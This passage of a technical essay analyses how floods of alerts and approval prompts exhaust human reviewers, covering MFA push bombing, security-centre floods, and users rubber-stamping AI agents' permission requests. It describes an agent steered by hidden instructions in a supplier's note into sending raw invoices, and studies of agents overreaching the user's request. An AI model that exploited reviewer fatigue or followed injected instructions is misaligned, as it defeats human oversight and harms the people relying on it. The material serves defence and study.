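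The best-known case of an ignored alert is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues describe it, citing Bloomberg. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system from FireEye, which flagged the attackers' malware. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

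In this case, the software and the first reviewers performed correctly, and the failure came at the second review. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert, but they infer this and do not report how many other alerts the team had. Distrust of a new system or confusion over who should respond could have caused the same failure. Investigators would need to know how long the queue was and how the team handled similar alerts on quieter days before attributing the failure to overload.

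### Noise as cover for an attack

Showing that attackers created noise on purpose to hide something else is even harder. Noise from any source can hide an attack, so investigators need evidence of the attackers' intent, such as their messages or plans. Giovanni's description of Stick explicitly states the purpose of a flood, but it is about a tool and a test rather than a real break-in.

The attacker in the database case caused more than a thousand alerts, which exposed the break-in rather than hiding it. Nearly all came from the attacker using the captured server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Yang and colleagues think the attack would have been difficult to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet.

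More of the attacks on the Illinois facility began outside the centre's working hours than during them, but Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose those hours because reviewers would be tired or absent. They point out that some attackers may have been working a normal day in another time zone.

Attackers can also overload a centre without meaning to. In early 2018, a new version of Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices, scanned the Illinois network so heavily that alerts rose far above their usual level. Such scanning is normally meant to find more devices to infect, but the extra alerts would have made anyone who broke in at the same time harder to notice.

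This background noise could also hide a deliberate flood. On the days of the first seven attacks for which counts survive, the total number of alerts ranged from about 31,000 to 164,000. If an attacker had added 50,000 filler alerts on a quiet day, the total would still have been well within that range, so a manager who watched only the daily count might not have noticed them.

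## Approval prompts for sign-ins and AI agents

Many systems leave the last decision to an ordinary user rather than a security analyst whose job is to look for attacks. The user answers yes or no while trying to get something else done. Phone prompts that confirm a sign-in work this way, and so do AI agents' requests for permission to act. Attackers have flooded users with sign-in prompts, and two of the companies they broke into have described the attacks. Researchers have measured how often users refuse harmful requests from AI agents.

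### Repeated sign-in requests

Many organisations require a second check after the password, known as multi-factor authentication or MFA. In a common version, an app on the user's phone shows a prompt and the user presses "approve" to finish signing in. Someone who has stolen the password can enter it repeatedly, sending the user a new prompt each time. According to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, an attacker can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time. The user may approve one by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because they think it is genuine. Security staff call this attack push bombing or MFA fatigue.

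This kind of flood needs no filler. Every request is harmful, and the attacker needs only one approval. If the user approves each request with probability q, the chance of at least one approval in n requests is:

**1 − (1 − q)^n**

Weinert (2022) reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accepted a simple request on the first try. If every later request also had a 1% chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent one user 100 requests would succeed about 63% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because annoyance may wear the user down, or lower, because someone who has refused 20 requests has probably realised that something is wrong. The estimate is more reliable when an attacker has 100 users' stolen passwords and sends each user one request. The chance that at least one user accepts is again about 63%, and no user receives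 repeated requests.

In September 2022, an attacker used repeated sign-in approval requests to get into Uber's systems. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The approval requirement blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. Uber did not say how many requests it took. The attacker then reached several employees' accounts and gained extra permissions in tools such as Slack, where they posted a message to the whole company.

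Cisco discovered a similar intrusion in May 2022. The attacker had taken over an employee's personal Google account, which held the employee's saved Cisco password. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, reported that the attacker combined repeated sign-in requests with phone calls. Over several days, callers claimed to be from support organisations the employee trusted, and the employee eventually accepted a request. The attacker then registered new devices that could approve sign-ins without the employee.

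These accounts establish that the attackers sent repeated requests and that one approval let them in. They are weaker evidence that the repetition caused the approval, particularly at Cisco, where the phone calls may have mattered more.

### What number matching changes

With number matching, the sign-in screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app. In an attack, that screen is the attacker's, so the target can't see the number. Sending more prompts gains the attacker nothing, as CISA points out, because every attempt produces a new number.

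An ordinary prompt relies on the user's judgement, which can fail when they are tired or distracted. Number matching requires the user to enter a number that they don't have during an attack, so even a user who wants to approve the request cannot do it with a tap. Microsoft's version uses a two-digit number, so a user who typed one at random would be right about once in 100 attempts.

Weinert reported that these attacks stopped in live customer environments when Microsoft turned on number matching and showed users the sign-in's location and the app involved. The post doesn't give the number of customers or the length of the studies, and it reports only the combined effect of the two measures. A large effect is easy to believe, though, because number matching is designed to prevent users from approving a sign-in with a reflexive tap.

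Number matching does not stop an attacker who persuades the user to type the right number. The callers in the Cisco case were already talking to the employee and could have read the number out. CISA therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up access).

A sign-in request that the user didn't start suggests that their password is no longer secret, because the prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password. CISA advises organisations to investigate refused requests, and Microsoft lets them change the password automatically, which ends the flood.

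Number matching would be little help with an AI agent, because the user has to judge whether the agent's next action is safe. The user started the session and can see the screen, so typing a number would not show that the action is safe.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Anthropic first reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It took the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively.

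A high approval rate is weak evidence of that, like a high override rate in a hospital, because most requests may be harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they look at plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so plans should have a higher rejection rate even if users read everything with equal care.

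The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed every command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

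Experienced users turn off approvals for AI agents more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be sensible, but an interruption prevents harm only if the user notices the problem before the agent has finished.

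Users' accounts suggest that their attention varies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants checked an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. Participants often understood what they could see and review, such as the agent's changes and logs, but were less sure what it did out of view.

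Careful reading may not be enough, because many prompts give little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only a question such as "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what they are approving. Even a short, familiar command can start a script whose contents the prompt does not show.

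### How often users refuse harmful requests

To find out whether users are rubber-stamping, researchers have to show them harmful requests and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing.)

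Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands were blatantly dangerous, so reluctance to refuse is a poor explanation for so many approvals. Most testers had probably stopped reading the prompts, which fits habituation.

The testers had less at stake than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early. The company published the results to support a new product default, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts.

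That classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Also blocking the commands the testers refused would therefore have cut the share of dangerous commands that passed from 11% to 10.4%.

The results also suggest that flooding reviewers like these would help an attacker little. If the earlier prompts caused the decline over a session, 50 harmless requests would raise the chance of approval from 83% to 95%, so the attacker would probably have succeeded without them.

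Better prompts can raise the refusal rate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested harmful actions that can look innocent in isolation. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

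The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
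| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

By the signal detection formulas given earlier, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the first version to 1.8 with the last, and the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. People became better at telling the requests apart and more willing to refuse.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two versions, which contained identical facts, was small enough to be due to chance. The fuller prompts also took at least twice as long as the short description, so a flood of the same size would use up more of the user's time. At the median times, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence view.

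In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed 8 safe actions and referred the other 10 to the participant. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

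| Group | Average prompts | Overreaching requests approved when shown | All overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| AI model screened actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Not all of these approvals were dangerous. People most often approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the first group's approval rate falls to 32%.

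Fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. The model's screening raised the share of overreaching requests from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10, which should have made people more suspicious, but they approved slightly more of them. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. Their high approval rate is harder to interpret because anyone who had chosen "never" did not see the request, and some of the group joined after random assignment had ended.

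Yan's study covered only 18 actions, so it provides little evidence about long sessions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated long sessions, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Under its central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked for approval of every action and in 62% when it never asked. The ranking of the policies depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, which is also a limitation of Turan's simulation.

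Harmful requests were common in both Hossain and colleagues' study and Yan's, and participants refused far more of them than Anthropic's testers did. This fits the rare-target effect, but the studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it. Anthropic's experiment is the closest of the three to a working day with an agent, in which a harmful request comes after many harmless ones.

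### Redesign the approval or stop asking

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. Users must do their own work while authorising the agent's actions, checking its results and foreseeing side effects. The information arrives faster than they can read it. Over time, people who delegate work to an agent may lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train new models on careless approvals, the models could learn the mistakes that users missed.

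They propose treating the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers would add deliberate pauses at important moments and build interfaces that help users catch up on what the agent is doing. Employers would train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between duties and have them keep practising their own skills.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, doubts that repeated human approval should be the standard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares the approver to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency. People asked to approve one action after another soon stop doing the job well.

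Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the records show on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for the result. The Next Web reports that Amazon also forbids some destructive actions outright and limits what each agent may do for a given task. Prevention depends mainly on those limits, because knowing who is responsible for deleting a database doesn't restore it.

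Both sides agree that constant requests make people worse reviewers, and Anthropic's experiment supports this. They disagree about whether better design can make human approval reliable enough to keep. Neither side offers its own measurements. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws largely on other kinds of automation, and Brandwine argues from experience and analogy.

Hossain and colleagues' results support redesigning the prompts, since fuller prompts raised refusals of unsafe requests from 45% to 76%, but their volunteers made only 12 decisions each. Anthropic's results support automation, but the company compared its classifier with people answering ordinary prompts. An experiment with well-designed prompts and one harmful request late in a long session would settle the matter, but there isn't one yet.

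The case for automating the review of routine requests is already strong. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that Anthropic's classifier was better than constant confirmation but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A person who sees three important requests a day may well review them carefully.

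### Flooding an agent's user

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat list from a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as threat T10, which covers attacks that exploit the limits of human attention when people check an agent's decisions. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and saving human review for high-risk ones. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) cites Franklin and colleagues, who also class approval fatigue as an attack. The paper acknowledges that its own prototype does not limit how many requests reach the user.

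OWASP's summary of T10 cites no real incident, and there seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately flooding an agent's user with permission requests. The sign-in attacks are the nearest precedent. An attacker would have to make the agent ask for permission many times, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

Accidental overload has already contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The paper concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Deliberately flooding a user with prompts could have the same effect, and once the user had turned the prompts off, the attacker's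 harmful action would not need approval.

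## Protecting reviewers from a flood

### Limits and costs at the source

An organisation can block filler before it reaches the queue by limiting how many escalations each sender may cause and rejecting anything beyond that without review. In the earlier example, an adversary who sent 20 filler cases an hour needed 480 of them to make a case wait four hours. If each account could cause only two escalations a day, the same flood would take 240 accounts. But the limit would also hurt an honest customer who made three unusual payments in a day.

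Such limits fail when one adversary can use many identities. Stick gave its packets random source addresses, so a limit per address would hardly have slowed it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) treats limits and identity checks as inseparable, because a sender can escape a limit on unverified accounts by opening more of them. Even verifying accounts doesn't solve the problem for a bank, since a thief may hold hundreds of stolen cards, each with a genuine owner.

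Removing the reward for sending filler deters only people who want that reward. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws and received a flood of bogus ones, many written with AI. According to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026), a threat to ban the senders did not stop the flood. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project decided to stop paying for reports from February 2026 but still accept them. That change would not deter an adversary who wanted to keep the maintainers busy while something else got through.

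Fees and other costs work against both kinds of sender, but they have to be high enough. Write n for the number of fillers, c for the cost of each, G for the adversary's gain if the harmful case passes and ΔP for how much the flood raises the chance of that. The flood is worth sending only if:

**n × c < ΔP × G**

Suppose 200 fillers would raise a $2,000 payment's chance of passing by 50 percentage points. The flood is then worth $1,000 to the attacker, so a cost of $5 per filler removes the profit. For a $200,000 payment, the cost would have to be $500, which no honest customer would accept.

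Naito reaches a similar result for a scheme that makes people wait at an office, with proof of identity, before each extra submission. If a submission is worth 10,000 and the sender's time is worth 30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 330 hours to deter them. Naito also explains why an older idea, making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email, did not work well. Any puzzle easy enough for honest senders' computers takes almost no effort for an attacker with more computing power.

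A limit on the number of submissions also encourages senders to make each one longer. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. An adversary could likewise send fewer filler submissions that each take longer to examine, which does just as much damage in Huang and Zhu's model of interrupted inspections. Naito therefore proposes charging for both the number of submissions and features that lengthen a review, such as page count. Nobody has yet tested the proposed formula against real review times.

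### Merging and throttling alerts

If filler reaches the queue, software can merge alerts about the same event, so that a thousand copies of one warning appear as a single line. This works against an adversary who repeats one pattern, but an adversary can get around it by varying the filler.

Throttling limits how fast alerts can reach an analyst. A common method, the token bucket, adds tokens to a store at a fixed rate until the store is full. Each alert uses up one token, and an alert that finds no token does not pass. Tokens accumulate in quiet periods, which allows a short burst of alerts through. In a long flood the bucket stays nearly empty, and alerts pass only as fast as new tokens arrive. With r new tokens a second and room for b tokens, the most alerts that can pass in T seconds is:

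**b + r × T**

Tedesco and Aickelin set r to 2 and b to 20, so a bucket could pass at most 140 alerts in a minute. They tested this on a recorded flood of about 7,300 packets a second from a hacking contest. Throttling cut their detector's alerts from 300,741 to 696 and its processing time from 18.5 seconds to 12.8.

They did not test whether an analyst could still have seen a real attack hidden in the flood. A single bucket for all alerts would probably have hidden such an attack, so they used many. Each step in their software's attack graph, a map of how an intruder could move through the network, had its own bucket. Alerts that matched no step had one bucket per detection rule. A flood of one kind of alert therefore could not use up the tokens for another. The software also counted the alerts it dropped, so the analyst would know there had been more.

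An alert about a real attack may still not appear individually if it shares a bucket with the filler. If a bucket receives 7,300 alerts a second and has two tokens for them, each alert has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of appearing individually. Adding buckets makes sharing less likely but lets more filler through. The detector had about 1,600 rules, and if each had its own bucket, an adversary who triggered them all could get 32,000 alerts past the throttle in one burst.

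The settings also protect the equipment far better than the analyst. Two alerts a second is 7,200 an hour, while the analyst in Erbacher's calculation clears 12 an hour. To match the analyst, a single bucket would have to slow to one token every five minutes. Throttling at least ends when the flood does, unlike the permanent exceptions to rules that *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes.

### Choosing which alerts to examine

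When analysts can't examine every alert, they usually start with the most serious class and work down until they run out of time. An adversary who knows this order can choose an attack that triggers only alerts in the lowest class.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and analysts have time for only one each day. An undetected attack through A gains the adversary 3, and one through B gains 1. The adversary knows how often the analysts choose each class but not which one they will choose today.

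| Chance that analysts examine A | Expected gain through A | Expected gain through B | Adversary's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Always examining A, the more serious class, guarantees the adversary a gain of 1. Choosing the class by coin toss is even worse for the organisation. The best policy gives the adversary the same expected gain from either attack, which here means examining A with probability 3/4 each day.

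Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, extended this reasoning to many classes of alert, attacks that may trigger several of them, and varying numbers of false alerts. The organisation commits to a probability for each possible order. The adversary then picks the attack with the highest value of:

**(1 − P(analysts detect it)) × G − K**

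Here K is the cost of the attack. Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, but a faster approximate method came very close to the best solution in tests. The tests used alerts about staff who looked at patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Software flagged, for example, an employee who shared a surname with the patient, and it produced 863,989 alerts in five weekdays. To keep the calculation manageable, the tests covered only three departments and 12 patients. They compared the fast method with the exact solution, so they did not measure how much the hospital would gain over its existing practice.

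A strict order also means that filler in the top class can take up all of analysts' time, because they must finish one class of alerts before starting the next. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a limit on the time analysts spend on each class, so filler can exhaust only its own class's share. Flooding a class still makes analysts less likely to open a harmful alert in it. The method was also not designed for floods, since it assumes that attacks cause a negligible share of all alerts and that past logs show how many alerts to expect.

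In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) let the policy for choosing which alerts to examine depend on how many alerts of each type are waiting. They trained it by alternating between learning the best attack against the current defences and learning the best defence against the attacks found so far. The simulated adversary knew the defence policy and could see which alerts analysts had already examined.

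Reviewing alerts in a fixed order of priority can leave an entire attack unexamined. In a test with Suricata, a free intrusion detector, the simulated network produced about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, and analysts could examine around 1,000. Suricata's top priority class alone contained about 48,100 of the false alerts, so the analysts would never have reached the second class, which contained all the alerts from a password-guessing attack.

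An adaptive policy can instead direct checks to the types of alert where an attack causes a large share of the alerts. In the test, one intrusion caused 2 alerts of a type that also had about 44,100 false alerts, and 862 of a type that had about 1,600 false alerts. Checking a random alert of the second type would find the intrusion about 35% of the time. Tong and colleagues report that their policy did 50% better overall than dividing the checks equally between types, which did much better than using Suricata's own priorities.

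In a second test, on card fraud, the adaptive policy typically reduced losses by at least 25% compared with the alternatives. These included the two earlier game-based methods, which sometimes did worse than an equal division because they planned for only one period at a time. However, against a simple adversary that always chose the most valuable attack within its budget, Yan and colleagues' method did 8% to 13% better than the adaptive policy. But an adversary that adapted could increase the losses under that method by nearly 18%.

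Misjudging the adversary's budget added only about 5% to losses in the intrusion test and less than 10% in the fraud test. A more important assumption is that analysts recognise an attack whenever they examine one of its alerts. The gains come entirely from choosing better alerts to examine, so an overloaded analyst who misjudges those alerts would lose some of the benefit.

### Tiers, roles and workload limits

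Tiered alerts are meant to save reviewers' attention for the most serious cases, often by interrupting them only for those. Routing by role sends an alert to whoever is best placed to judge it, for example, to a pharmacist instead of the prescriber.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on hospital prescribing alerts. In the 22 studies that checked whether the prescription changed after the alert, prescribers accepted an average of 38.67% of alerts that interrupted them with a pop-up and 61.57% of those that reached them in other ways. Of the common alternatives to a plain pop-up, only sending alerts to pharmacists appeared to raise acceptance. Tiering alerts, requiring a reason for an override and adding a button for the usual correction did not appear to help.

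The result for pharmacists is based on four studies and the researchers' inspection of a graph. It makes sense, though, because a pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts and call the prescriber about the rest. A higher acceptance rate may therefore reflect better advice more than better attention. Hussain and colleagues also counted any later change to the prescription as acceptance, including changes the prescriber might have made anyway. In the three studies that used both methods, counting later changes gave about twice the acceptance rate of counting clicks in the pop-up.

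An adversary can exploit severity tiers by submitting filler that scores as severe, to interrupt reviewers, and making a harmful case score as mild, to avoid their attention. Routing cases by role can also help the adversary because it moves the load to another person, and a hospital's few pharmacists may be easier to overwhelm than its many prescribers.

Assignment software can protect reviewers from a flood by setting a fixed limit on how many cases each one receives. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called DeCCaF, which learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. For each batch of cases, it searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps every analyst within their limit. Because the limits apply to the whole batch,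 DeCCaF can save a skilled analyst for the cases where that skill matters most.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided them between nine simulated analysts and a second model. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with existing methods, and was significantly better than the main alternative in five of six scenarios.

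The limits keep a flood from reaching the analysts, but in DeCCaF the model must decide the extra cases. If analysts can handle 480 cases in a day and 560 arrive, the model decides 80. The simulated analysts judged cases equally well no matter how many they had seen, so the test can't show whether the limits prevent fatigue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) goes further by making the penalty for sending a case to a person depend on the state of the queue.

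### Automated triage

Automated triage shortens the queue by letting software close alerts that look harmless. Suppose the software closes 90% of harmless alerts and 5% of harmful ones. In the first section's example, the reviewer would receive about 29 cases instead of 209, and 30% of them would be harmful instead of 4.3%. The reviewer would have more time for each case and more reason to expect harm. A flood of 1,800 ordinary fillers would add only 180 cases to the queue.

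There are few published results from real operations. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones, and reports that it meaningfully reduced the workload while missing few attacks. The clearest figures from 2026, given in the first section, are for Anthropic's classifier, which raised very few false alarms but missed a substantial share of dangerous actions.

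A triage model is itself a scoring model, so an adversary can evade it. A harmful case that has already triggered an alert can still avoid human review by looking like the alerts that the software closes. The adversary could also learn which fillers the software keeps, and then 180 of those would add as much to the reviewers' queue as 1,800 unselected ones.

Software that imitates analysts may also learn their bad habits. Target conditioning would fill its training data with dismissals of the attacker's harmless pattern, so the software could automatically close the real attack, even after the analysts who had learned to dismiss the pattern had left. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would help catch this, but it would use some of the time that triage saves.

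### Planted test cases

None of these measures shows whether reviewers are still catching harmful cases. Airport security tests this directly with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener flags it, and then tells the screener that it was a test. An organisation can do the same with fake payments or dangerous-looking commands, as long as approving them has no effect.

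Small tests can detect only large declines. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted cases, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. This interval rules out a true rate of 90% but not 80%, so a manager could not tell whether a reviewer who used to catch 80% had become worse. Measuring a rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 planted cases, and to within 5 points about 370.

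The timing of tests also matters. If twenty tests are spread at random over a 40-hour week, a two-hour flood will contain one on average. Naito suggests regular audits with planted errors to detect gradual decline, but these are less suited to a short attack. To learn how reviewers cope with a flood, an organisation would have to plant more tests when the queue is long and reviewers have the least time for them.

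The tests must also resemble what an adversary would send. Reviewers who recognise tests may pass them all and still miss real attacks. Blatant tests, like the commands Anthropic showed its testers, can reveal that people have stopped reading, but they are weak evidence of whether reviewers would catch subtle attacks.

Planted cases may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it, because they make cases that look harmful less rare. In the earlier example of a flood, the best policy would stop between three and four of the nine harmful cases in a queue of about 2,000. If the organisation added 20 planted cases and treated missing one as seriously as missing an attack, the best policy would stop about five of the nine. The reviewer would have only 1% more work, but would also stop more harmless cases.

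### When capacity runs out

An organisation must also decide what happens to cases that nobody has time to review. Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour and normally receives 50. An adversary sends 550 filler cases in one hour, and the reviewer picks cases at random from the 600 that arrive.

If the system lets unreviewed cases pass, a harmful case that arrives in that hour has a 90% chance of going through without review. If the system holds unreviewed cases, the flood doesn't help the harmful case get through, but nine in ten honest customers have to wait. With spare capacity for only 10 cases an hour, the reviewer needs 54 hours to clear the backlog of 540, so an adversary could bring the service close to a standstill with one hour of filler every two days.

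A third option is to block unreviewed cases automatically. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security centre where the system acts on every alert unless an analyst reviews and dismisses it. The detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless activity, and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. The table compares the paper's results with what the same detectors and analysts would achieve if unreviewed alerts passed.

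| Share of alerts that analysts review | Attacks stopped, unreviewed alerts blocked | Harmless activity stopped, unreviewed alerts blocked | Attacks stopped, unreviewed alerts passed | Harmless activity stopped, unreviewed alerts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 88.5% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 11% | 0.1% |

When the system blocks by default, a flood leads it to stop more attacks, because analysts have fewer chances to dismiss a real one by mistake. But it also stops 18 times as much harmless activity. That result would suit an adversary who wants to disrupt the organisation, but not one who wants a particular attack to succeed.

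Even without a formal default, reviewers will choose for themselves what to skip. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), congestion makes reviewers more selective about which AI outputs they check, because checking one output delays the others. If the system treats a skipped check as approval, the result is the same as letting cases pass.

Naito prefers to set a firm limit on the total time reviewers spend and hold unfinished work for later. This guarantees that each case gets a proper review when its turn comes, but it doesn't limit the backlog. If the load keeps growing, extra staff only postpone the problem. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito suggests rationing reviews by lottery or by a quota for each sender. A lottery among cases would favour whoever sent the most, so a lottery meant to protect against a flood would have to draw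 from verified senders.

The default when the review queue is full can vary by case. A bank could release small payments and hold large ones, while a programming agent could continue with changes that are easy to undo and wait for permission to delete a database. An adversary could then use a flood to get many small harmful payments through, so the bank would also need to limit the total it releases unreviewed.

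## How each attack makes the other easier

An organisation that moves its threshold to stop one attack makes the other easier. Lowering the threshold helps flooding because the system escalates more harmless cases, while raising it helps evasion because a harmful case needs a smaller change to fall below it.

### Both attacks at once

In the first section's example, 10 of 10,000 cases are harmful. Suppose an adversary disguises the harmful cases so that the system escalates only 40% of them. The adversary also sends enough filler to add 1,800 escalations, so the reviewer catches only 30% of the harmful cases escalated. Six harmful cases score below the threshold, and the reviewer approves 2.8 of the other four on average, so 8.8 of the 10 get through.

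| | Cases in the queue | Harmful cases the reviewer stops | Harmful cases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 209 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Evasion alone | 204 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Flood alone | 2,009 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Both | 2,004 | 1.2 | 8.8 |

Each attack adds less when the other is already under way. A flood lets 5.4 more harmful cases through without evasion but only 2.4 more with it, because flooding doesn't affect cases that never reach the reviewer. An adversary with limited resources might do better to put them all into one attack.

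Evasion makes harmful cases rarer in the queue, which should make the reviewer more reluctant to stop them. The table doesn't include this effect. If missing a harmful case is as bad as stopping a harmless one, a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 who follows the best policy stops 68% of harmful cases when there are 9 among 200 harmless ones, but only 58% when there are 4. Evasion can therefore cause a little of the same harm as a flood, even if the attacker adds no filler.

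*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) formally models real attacks hidden among feints. The real attacks in the model still trigger alerts, so it covers flooding reviewers but not lowering risk scores. The two attacks interact mainly through the organisation's response to each.

### The conflict over the threshold

Suppose the organisation discovers that it is missing disguised cases and lowers its threshold, which raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The reviewers can handle 600 cases a day. Their daily load rises from 209 cases to about 509, so their spare capacity falls from 391 cases to about 91.

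Before the change, an adversary sending ordinary harmless cases would have needed about 19,550 of them to use up the reviewers' spare capacity. After the change, about 1,820 are enough. The flood needs less than a tenth as many cases, although the false alarm rate is only two and a half times as high.

Raising the threshold helps with the flood but makes evasion cheaper, as the earlier example of a case with three warning signs showed.

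*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured evasion at several thresholds in a system that protects websites. A fast model checks every request and escalates the suspicious ones to a second stage, either a person or a slower AI model. The researchers set each threshold by choosing a false alarm rate.

They then tried to disguise up to 100 attacks by repeatedly editing each request and keeping the versions with the lowest scores. They allowed 300 queries per attack against Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and 150 against Clef, from Cloudflare. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary requests would fully occupy a second stage that can examine ten requests per second.

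| False alarm rate | Attacks disguised from Jev | Attacks disguised from Clef | Ordinary requests a second to fill the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 26% | 200 |
| 1% | 71% | 75% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 97% | 10,000 |

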